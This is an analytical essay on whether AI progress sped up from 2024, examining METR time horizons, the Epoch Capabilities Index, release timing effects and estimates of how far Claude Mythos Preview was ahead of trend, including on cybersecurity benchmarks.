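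An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, suggested that the horizon might add little information to a plain accuracy score. It also noted that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. A commenter replied that this noise hardly affects the broader finding of exponential growth. Lewis doesn't dispute that finding either. It wasn't a given that AI would fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR had to discover this by timing people. But Lewis questions whether twice the horizon means twice the capability.

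If every added minute of time horizon represented the same amount of progress, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, because it added 426 minutes to a total of 293. Lewis considers this absurd for a minor version number. He admits that the example is a little unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above trend and its horizon is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the gain was only about 40% of the previous total. But the same problem arises with any step that more than doubles the horizon, because it adds more than all earlier gains combined.

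Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects how long tasks take people more than how machines improve. As a task becomes harder for someone, the time they need may grow exponentially. A child who doesn't know the multiplication tables takes many times as long as an adult to work out 7 × 8, and an adult without mathematical training might need weeks for a question that a doctoral student answers in an hour, but few people would say their abilities differ by the same factor. If human times do grow this way, steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon, and the logarithm of the horizon would be a better measure of ability.

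METR and Epoch AI already use the logarithm when they fit trends, so this part of the criticism affects how people read the chart more than the evidence for a change in 2024. But neither a logarithm nor the ECI is guaranteed to have equal units. The ECI converts benchmark scores into capability using an S-shaped curve, and only the curve's position and steepness can differ between benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch AI chose this curve because it is the usual one, but others might fit the scores equally well. Lewis accepts that a different curve would probably change only small details, and he is more worried about the choice of tests.

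### How new tests could have bent both lines

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post that put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, considered whether METR's choice of coding tasks had produced the speed-up. It checked this against the ECI, which draws on many more kinds of test. Progress on the ECI also became about twice as fast in early 2024, so the two separate measures seemed to confirm each other.

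Lewis thinks the measures may share the same fault. His explanation for the ECI begins with the many new benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards. Most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. As an index adds many such tests, what it measures changes slightly.

A made-up example shows how a change in the weight given to each skill could bend the trend line. Suppose models gain 4 points a year in knowledge and 12 in reasoning, and neither rate changes. If the tests give knowledge three-quarters of the weight and reasoning one-quarter, the index rises by 6 points a year. If new tests reverse those weights, it rises by 10. The chart would show a clear acceleration even though neither skill was improving faster.

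Lewis points to the place in the METR suite where short tasks give way to long ones. The shortest tasks are single steps, such as picking the right file, and make up about the first quarter of the total score. Most of the others are longer projects with many steps in a row. A small gain in a model's success rate on each step barely changes its score on single-step tasks, but it greatly raises the chance of finishing a long project. Steady improvement could therefore look slow on the short tasks and fast once models reach the long ones. Lewis finds that scores did begin to climb faster at about the point where the long tasks begin.

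Several facts fit his account. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, or about twice as sharply without a setting in the fit that holds the differences down. WeirdML separates models only weakly, and it shows no bend. When METR's statistician changed its test data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Lewis says this happens because METR fits one curve to short and long tasks, when the two follow curves of different steepness. METR's explanation, which is compatible with his, is that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and its formula can allow for that only by making the whole curve shallower.

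*WeirdML Time Horizons* makes the WeirdML results comparable with METR's horizons by converting them into task lengths, using estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every five months. A single trend fitted the data well, but there may be a jump between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 1.9 hours in June 2024, and o1-preview, which had one of 6.2 hours three months later. At the usual rate, that increase would have taken eight to nine months. From o1-preview to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was if anything slightly longer than before, at six or seven months. On this test, reasoning models may have brought a jump but no lasting change in the rate of progress.

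### Reasons to think the speed-up is real

Sharper tests alone should not make the ECI trend bend, because the index is fitted with a separate slope for each benchmark. If a new test separates models twice as sharply as an old one, the fit should give it a steeper slope and leave the models' estimated capabilities roughly unchanged. Lewis recognises this, so his argument depends on the tests having changed what they measure, or on their curves having different shapes. Both are plausible, but the rise in sharpness is only indirect evidence for either.

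METR's formula has no separate slope for each task, so it is more exposed to the problem. The LessWrong reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own slope and still found a visible kink when it added the older models to the newer data. Models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit poorly on a single smooth trend. This is the best available evidence against the idea that differences in sharpness explain the whole bend, but it isn't conclusive. The reanalysis still assumes that average difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and if that relationship differs between short and long tasks, the difference could explain why the kink remains.

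Models released at about the same time also differed greatly. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an ECI of 129.4, while o1, which OpenAI released a month later, had 142.7. A set of tests that favours reasoning would exaggerate this gap, but it would not explain why o1 could solve problems that GPT-4o could not. The new kind of training clearly brought a large improvement on those problems. Lewis's criticism is a bigger problem for estimates of the slope, which depend on comparing gaps between models released years apart.

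One can accept his philosophical point and still care about the bend. A company that wants to know when models will handle eight-hour programming tasks doesn't need a universal unit of capability. If the horizon for programming tasks used to double every six months and now doubles every four, the company should plan for an earlier date. But it can infer little from that change about how quickly models are improving at negotiating contracts.

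Lewis would prefer to use economic measures where possible, because the amount people will pay for a better model at least has a clear meaning. He admits that these measures have faults too. Spending depends on products, habits and competition as well as a model's abilities, and businesses may start using an ability long after it appears. His essay has drawn little detailed criticism so far, and he remarked that a copy he posted on LessWrong had gone largely unnoticed.

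### What evidence would decide

The most direct way to test whether new benchmarks caused the bend would be for Epoch AI to calculate the index twice with the same models, once using only benchmarks from before 2024 and once using only later ones. If the bend appeared in both versions, the arrival of new benchmarks could not be the cause. However, the best recent models score close to the maximum on many old benchmarks, while GPT-4 and its contemporaries score close to zero on many new ones. The first version would therefore be least reliable for recent models, and the second for older ones.

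METR could similarly fit a trend to the longer tasks alone. Lewis says that METR's original paper already contains such a fit, and that it was steeper than the trend for the full suite. If the kink in 2024 disappears without the short tasks, he is probably right about the join. Adding more long tasks would help only if older models attempted them too, and some of those models are no longer available.

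The two explanations also imply different results on new tests. If reasoning models sped up progress because companies can train them on problems with answers that are easy to check, scores in mathematics and programming should accelerate even on tests that separate models weakly. Scores in fields where answers are hard to check should rise at their old pace, even on tests that separate models strongly. If the acceleration comes from the tests instead, it should appear on tests that separate models strongly, whatever the subject. WeirdML cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it separates models weakly and also restricts them in ways that recent training did not prepare them for. Better evidence would come from a test that separates models strongly in a field such as legal drafting, with expert marking and scores for models from 2023 onwards.

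## How timescale and release dates change the picture

The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 comes from several years of data. Most people judge AI progress over a much shorter time, often by comparing a new model with the last one they used. The best score can change only when a developer releases something, so over a few weeks it either stays the same or jumps, while over a few years the jumps look like a gradual rise.

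### The same record over different lengths of time

This table lists every model that set a record on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2026, using the scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026. The gains come from unrounded scores.

| Released | Model | ECI | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
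| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 |
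| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The record rose by only 0.3 points during the first year, which looks like a standstill, and then by 6.6 points on a single day in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. Whether GPT-5 looks like a small step or a large one depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It beat the previous record by 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at 14 points a year, but it scored 24 points more than GPT-4.

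The record's flat first year is less certain than it looks. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version OpenAI released three months later scored only 121.9. The record in February 2024 was 4.6 points above that later version's score.

The choice of window also affects how many months of progress a step seems to represent. o1-preview scored 135.8, 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gain equals nearly five months of progress at 14 points a year, slightly less at Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 15 points a year, and almost a year at the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out 12 weeks before, so o1-preview was about two months ahead of the faster trend and about nine months ahead of the slower one. The slower rate is the right one for judging whether o1-preview broke the earlier trend, while the faster rate shows how the step compares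 with the progress that followed.

From September 2024 to August 2026, the record rose by 32.5 points. Dividing those two years into shorter windows gives very different impressions of the pace:

| Length of window | Smallest gain | Largest gain | As a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0 | 6.6 | 0 to 80 |
| Three months | 0.8 | 6.6 | 3 to 27 |
| One year | 12.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 to 20 |
| Two years | 32.5 | 32.5 | 16 |

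Eleven of the 24 months had no new record. Someone checking monthly would have seen progress repeatedly stop and restart, but yearly checks would have shown a large gain each time.

A simple formula explains the pattern:

measured rate = b + (e₂ − e₁) / T

Here b is the slope of the trend line in points a year, T is the length of the window in years, and e₁ and e₂ are the record's distances above the trend line at the start and end of the window (negative if it is below). Since September 2024, the record has ranged from 4.3 points below the line, on the day before OpenAI released o1, to 1.7 points above it, on the day of the release, so e₁ and e₂ have never differed by more than 6 points. A 6-point difference changes the measured rate by 24 points a year over a three-month window, but by only 2 over a three-year window. The trend line takes about five months to rise 6 points. The measured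 rate depends mostly on individual releases in windows much shorter than that, and mostly on the slope in windows of several years.

For example, no model beat Claude Fable 5 for 12 weeks after its release on 9 June 2026, and by the end of August the record was more than two months behind the trend. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports scores of 164 and 166 respectively in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both were close to the trend value of 165.3 for 3 September, although progress had seemed to stall in August and then leap. Lee's scores come from a slightly different edition of the index, so this comparison is accurate only to about a point.

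Epoch AI also calculated how far the next record-setting model could fall from the trend line. For 3 September, the 90% prediction interval ran from 162 to 171, equivalent to more than seven months of progress. A single new model would therefore be weak evidence about the trend unless it fell well outside the usual scatter.

### How long each model stays in front

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, o1's, lasted 98 days. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) counts twenty leaders since GPT-4 as of October 2026, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

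The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead at release, so rivals needed a long time to catch up, and competition has become much fiercer since. It adds that the steps between leaders now come faster but are smaller. They are smaller than the two steps of about 6 points in late 2024, but the 11 steps after o1 averaged 1.8 points, almost twice the average of the four in the first half of 2024.

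Frequent releases should also produce small steps. At 14 points a year, a model released seven weeks after the last one would score 1.9 points higher. With only one release a year, the same pace would produce a single step of 14 points. Readers can therefore infer little about the pace from the size of the steps unless they also know the time between them.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the increase is too small to mean anything. Claude 3 Opus, for example, overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If a new leader had to win by at least one point, GPT-4 would have stayed in front until April 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo overtook it.

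Recalculating the index can reverse the order of models. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI had Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead. Claude Fable 5 is listed in the table as a record-holder, but it was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the data used to analyze GPT-4's lead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates, which should make close results easier to judge.

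A list of record-holders also leaves out important models that narrowly missed the record. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice its predecessor's METR time horizon, but its ECI of 155.0 was a tenth of a point below the record when it came out, so the table omits it but includes GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day.

The leading model may differ between indexes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its own index, but Astra was ahead on the ECI.

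### Splitting an advance or holding it back

A company whose internal models improve steadily can show the public a series of small steps by releasing a model every month, or one large step by releasing one a year. The monthly schedule also produces 12 records a year instead of one, so the number of launches or records is a poor measure of speed. Release timing can also distort a fitted trend, so Epoch AI repeated its test for acceleration using a value for every day.

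Delays have a less obvious effect. If every model reaches the public three months after the company finishes it, the public curve has the same shape as the internal one, three months later. The apparent pace changes only if the delay changes:

public gain = b × (T − change in delay)

Suppose a company makes 14 points of internal progress a year, and its delay before release grows from two months to five over a year. The public then sees nine months of progress in 12, or 10.5 points. If the delay shrinks back to two months the next year, the public sees 15 months of progress, or 17.5 points. This would look like a sharp acceleration on a chart of releases, although the company's research had not sped up.

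OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date can matter. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI first published results for o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1, but did not release o3 until 16 April 2025. The model was about one month ahead of trend by release date and five months ahead by publication date. Using the publication date, the record would have risen by more than 10 points in four days that December, then by less than 3 points in the seven and a half months up to GPT-5. Using release dates, it rose more steadily over the same period, in four steps of at most 2.5 points. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so the released model's score may overstate how capable o3 was in December.

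A company can also hold back a model it considers dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner organisations had already been using it to find and fix software flaws. These partners therefore had the new capability before other users, and the ECI table has no entry for the model. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged similar to Mythos at cyberattacks, if slightly worse. When a rival releases a comparable model, holding one back delays the public record only briefly. Without such a rival, the record would stay flat for longer and then rise more sharply.

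Releases by different companies also tend to cluster. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with several other models in the same ten days. The models had been in development for much longer than that, but a reader could easily mistake the cluster of releases for a sudden acceleration.

Outsiders could correct for this if developers published results by the date they finished training each model. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. A base model has only been through pretraining, and its perplexity is calculated from its loss. Such a series could separate research progress from the release schedule, though it would miss gains from later training.

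### What different users see

People who use the best model every day experience progress as a series of small changes. The median gain in the table is 2 points. With the slopes given earlier, that would raise a score of 50% to about 60% on ARC-AGI and 54% on WeirdML. A gain that size may make no difference to ordinary requests. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi expected Claude Fable 5.2 to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended it for long or difficult tasks. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi still mostly used Opus 5.5. Such a user may not notice any change from a new record until they try a harder task.

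Someone who tries the best model once a year always sees a big improvement, but the month they choose affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Someone who checked at the end of each August would have seen yearly gains of 4 points in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 12.5 in 2026, and might conclude that progress had peaked. If they had checked at the end of each November instead, they would have seen gains of about 10 points in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and might conclude that progress was still accelerating.

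Free users can miss several improvements and then get them all at once. The last version of GPT-4o in the ECI data scored 129.4. When OpenAI moved users from that model to GPT-5 in August 2025, those who had never tried a reasoning model could gain up to 20.6 points overnight, or nearly 18 months of progress. Those who had been using o3 gained less than 3 points. This difference helps explain why people disagreed about GPT-5. The 20.6-point gain is an upper limit because Epoch AI tested GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, and users may get much weaker answers when the model has less time to reason.

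A later release isn't always more capable, either. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026, but GPT-5.5 Instant, released 12 days later, scored 143.6. People who used only Instant had a model whose score the best models had passed more than a year earlier.

People who use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, see roughly the same curve after a delay. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail by a year or less. If the delay stays constant, these users see progress at the same rate as everyone else, and a jump at the frontier reaches them later.

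Mollick's comparison covers the 30 months between his two books on AI, long enough for individual releases to matter little. He describes the growth in METR's time horizon, from four-minute tasks in 2024 to 17-hour tasks in April 2026, as "startlingly regular". The 17-hour figure is above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable. He also counts 180 models better than GPT-4 was at its release, 19 of which can run on a modern smartphone.

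### When a longer view misleads

A long window gives a reliable estimate of the rate of progress only if that rate stays constant. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI record rose by about 10 points a year on average, but that average combines a slow period and a fast one. Extending the average rate to June 2026 gives a score of about 158, more than 4 points below Claude Fable 5's actual score.

A long window helps show whether a single release was a jump, but one that is too long can completely hide a recent acceleration. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. That is a doubling roughly every 200 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 190 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who compared only these three models would conclude that the pace had not changed, although METR's doubling time since 2024 is about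 half the long-run figure.

A large enough jump remains visible even over a long period. The ECI looks smooth over several years because no single step has been large compared with the total rise of 36 points. A 30-point gain from one model, equal to more than two years of progress, would still stand out on a chart covering a decade, just as nuclear weapons do on a chart of explosive power covering centuries.

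An average over many skills can also rise smoothly when individual skills do not. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the ECI based on mathematics tests, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Over 30 months, Mollick saw AI go from terrible to superhuman at mathematical problems while it remained bad at writing long texts.

The rule is least useful when people care about a fixed standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Because this standard is pass-or-fail, the first model to meet it will look like a sudden breakthrough over any time window, even if it is only slightly better than the one before.

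## Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Estimates of how far ahead of trend it was then range from under a month to ten months. Much of the spread arises because people compared Mythos with different sets of models on different tests. It was about five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own models, but only one or two months ahead of the trend in the best models from all companies. Its lead was probably larger on some cybersecurity tests. Scores published since the announcement give little sign that it started a faster trend.

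### Anthropic's own measurement

In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It applies Epoch AI's statistical method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks connect Epoch AI's data with Anthropic's, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's ECI scores.

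Anthropic gave the clearest figures nine days later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. A straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos is 5.8 points above that line:

5.8 ÷ (13.6 ÷ 12) = 5.1 months ahead of trend

Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead, which is within the normal scatter. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic admitted Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, which it was withholding.

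The score for Mythos is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the results for Mythos varied widely. The company considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

The scale may also contain a mistake. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, passes on a claim that Anthropic set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points. That would inflate the scores but not the number of months ahead, because it would increase the gap and the slope by the same factor.

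### One jump, several slopes

In the first card, Anthropic reported slope ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the rate of progress after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that with the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it speeds up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

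Both ratios describe the same few models. They differ because the gain is spread over different lengths of time. If every model up to the breakpoint is on trend, and a new model is m months ahead of trend when it arrives T months later, then

slope ratio = (T + m) ÷ T = 1 + m ÷ T

Mythos came 2 months after Opus 4.6 and 4.4 months after Opus 4.5. For a model 5.1 months ahead of trend, the formula gives a ratio of about 3.6 if the break is at Opus 4.6 and 2.2 if it is at Opus 4.5. With the break at Opus 4.5, the second line must also pass near Opus 4.6, which lowers the ratio to about 1.9, close to Anthropic's figure. A break a year before Mythos would give about 1.4.

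The ratio of 4.28 implies a slightly larger jump than the second card does. Two months at 4.28 times the old rate is about 8.6 months of progress, which puts the model 6.6 months ahead of trend.

A single model can therefore produce almost any slope ratio, depending on where the analyst puts the break. The ratio would describe a new rate of progress only if later models stayed on the steeper line. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether they would.

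### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

The AECI chart shows only Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. Naam accepted that Mythos broke the trend of earlier Claude models. But he argued that progress in AI as a whole had not sped up, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed that the analysis was meaningful.

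Naam's chart relies on Anthropic's data, so it doesn't provide a second, independent measurement of Mythos, as a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out. The conversion also assumes that Mythos would do as well on Epoch AI's tests as older Claude models with similar AECI scores would have.

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, partly avoids these problems. It uses published benchmark results and Epoch AI's code to estimate an ECI of 160.35 for Mythos. This is about one month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed programming test with a better one and adding several other benchmarks raises the estimate to 161.5, which is two months ahead of the trend, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months. Converting the AECI score directly gives an ECI of 161.

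The record at the time was 158.6, so these estimates put Mythos two or three points above it, which is an ordinary gain for a new record.

Epoch AI's scores for other Claude models support Naam's account:

| Released | Model | ECI | Gap to the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | −4.0 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | −3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | −3.1 |
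| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | −3.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | −0.1 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (estimates) | 160.4 to 161.5 | +2 to +3 |

Anthropic's best model was at least three points behind for most of 2025. Between November and April, the record rose 5.5 points, while Anthropic's best score rose about 11. A little over half of the extra gain closed the gap, and the rest put Anthropic ahead.

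In the same Epoch AI data, a straight line through the nine Claude models that set a new best for Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, rises 14 points a year. All nine are within two points of the line, but the estimates for Mythos are five or six points above it. By those estimates, Mythos is four to five months ahead of the trend for earlier Claude models and one or two months ahead of the industry trend. The disagreement between Anthropic and Naam therefore has more to do with which trend they used than with which index.

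Zvi prefers to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. He expects it to share the weaknesses that made them score poorly on the ECI, so if it no longer lags, Anthropic's next models should be stronger than the old trend suggested. His comparison is sensible for forecasting Anthropic's models, but Naam's is the better guide to whether AI as a whole sped up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 161.7, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

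*How good is Mythos?* also dates other models from when they became generally available, but Mythos from when Anthropic announced it. This makes Mythos look further ahead, as o3 does when dated from its first published results. Claude Fable 5, the next Anthropic model to beat the industry's record, came out two months after Mythos, and anyone could use it. It was only about half a point above the industry's trend line.

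### Why the cybersecurity estimates disagree

Mythos became famous for its cybersecurity skills, and estimates differ most in this area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index built like the ECI. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

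*How good is Mythos?* had pooled a smaller set of tests a month earlier. Its median estimates put Mythos 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. The 90th percentile for Mythos was 2.6 months, below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

Part of the reason is that testers had used two versions of Mythos. Some early results came from an internal checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. When *How good is Mythos?* came out, no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute later reported that the April version had completed it in three of ten attempts.

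The two analyses also disagree about whether the CyberGym benchmark is saturated. Mythos scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as a good test with room for improvement, so the small difference is its strongest evidence against a big jump. Epoch AI thinks the test is essentially saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the tasks lack a clear enough description, which would limit scores to about 95%, and it suspects that the true limit is lower. If Epoch AI is right, the small difference is only weak evidence against a big jump.

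By June, Epoch AI could also use newer, unsaturated benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Much of the lead it found for Mythos came from these tests. Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on ExploitGym and chose 65%, but any limit of 50% or more gave similar results.

*How good is Mythos?* estimates the lead separately on each test and takes the median. This keeps one unusual score from distorting the result, but it can also hide a real improvement that shows up only on the hardest tests. For example, if a model is one month ahead on three saturated tests and eight months ahead on two harder ones, its median lead is one month.

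Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for the version that partners used, because it draws on later results and harder tests. However, it mostly covers skill at exploiting known weaknesses in software. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so it could not measure how far ahead Mythos was at that.

The easier of the institute's two simulated networks shows how the choice of score can make progress look sudden. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. The share of complete runs therefore rose from 0% to 30%. But Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, so the improvement looks much smaller when measured in steps.

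Scott Alexander, another blogger, made a similar point about Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Scores on it rose from 17% to 100% in 18 months, which he considers continuous progress. Zvi largely accepts this, but thinks Mythos was also an unusually large step in practice.

### Single benchmarks and METR's limit

On individual tests outside cybersecurity, *How good is Mythos?* finds that Mythos's lead ranges from zero to ten months. The largest lead is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, where Mythos scored 93.9%. The best scores there had barely changed for almost a year, which makes any gain look like a lot of progress.

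The test also has serious faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found 82 flawed, often because their tests rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so Mythos's score means it passed more than 50 of them. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that Mythos may have memorised some of the answers. Anthropic considered this and concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement.

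On SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of problems designed to avoid these faults, Mythos was about three months ahead of trend. It was 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on trend at operating a computer. GPT-5.5 or its Pro version scored slightly higher than Mythos on tests of web research and working in a terminal. This unevenness helps explain why Mythos had a larger lead on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's tests. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and long, independent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the highest ECI scores.

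METR's time horizon should have been a good measure of performance on those longer tasks. From the AECI score, Todd predicted a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six hours. But METR could only report that Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, a figure that caused alarm when it appeared on METR's chart in May.

We can't tell from that figure whether Mythos was a jump. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 129 days gives about 17 hours two months later. A true value of 17 hours would put Mythos on trend relative to Opus 4.6, while Todd's 40 hours would put it more than five months ahead. METR's result is consistent with both.

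### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that Mythos was a much larger model. Anthropic charged about five times as much for it as for Opus, and Todd infers from this that it was about five times the size. Nostalgebraist had also suspected a big increase in training compute.

The release of Opus 4.7 supports this. If Anthropic had found a general way to make its models better, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, but it was close to the old trend line. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concludes that the extra size put Mythos above trend. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on text written by Mythos, without which it might have scored lower.

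It is less clear that the compute was unusual for the industry. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess by Greenblatt that training Mythos took about 10^27 operations, and notes that this is roughly what the long-run trend in compute would predict. The compute could still have been a large increase for Anthropic, which would fit the evidence that Mythos was a jump for the company but not for the industry.

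Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, but it gives no details because it considers them commercially or scientifically sensitive. This is compatible with the explanation that the gains came from the model's size. Zvi thinks Anthropic worked out how to train such a large model usefully, and doing so would need both new research and more compute.

Chance is a weaker explanation. Fable 5 was also well above the old trend line for Claude models, so a faulty measurement of Mythos can't fully explain the result. Still, Todd rightly warns that one model should hardly change anyone's estimate of a trend, and the score for Mythos was especially uncertain.

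It would matter more if AI had sped up the research itself. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic judged that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, however quickly they work. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take about ten times as much help from AI.

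In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt questions both the survey and this calculation. He estimates that AI helped Anthropic about as much as making its staff work 1.55 times as fast. His rough model of the effect on progress is

research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

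The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. With no extra compute for experiments, a labour speed-up of 4 would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a speed-up of about 5.3 would double its pace. Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take ten times the help it had measured is therefore far more conservative than Greenblatt's. Greenblatt says the exponents are uncertain. With his own figure of 1.55 for the labour speed-up, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

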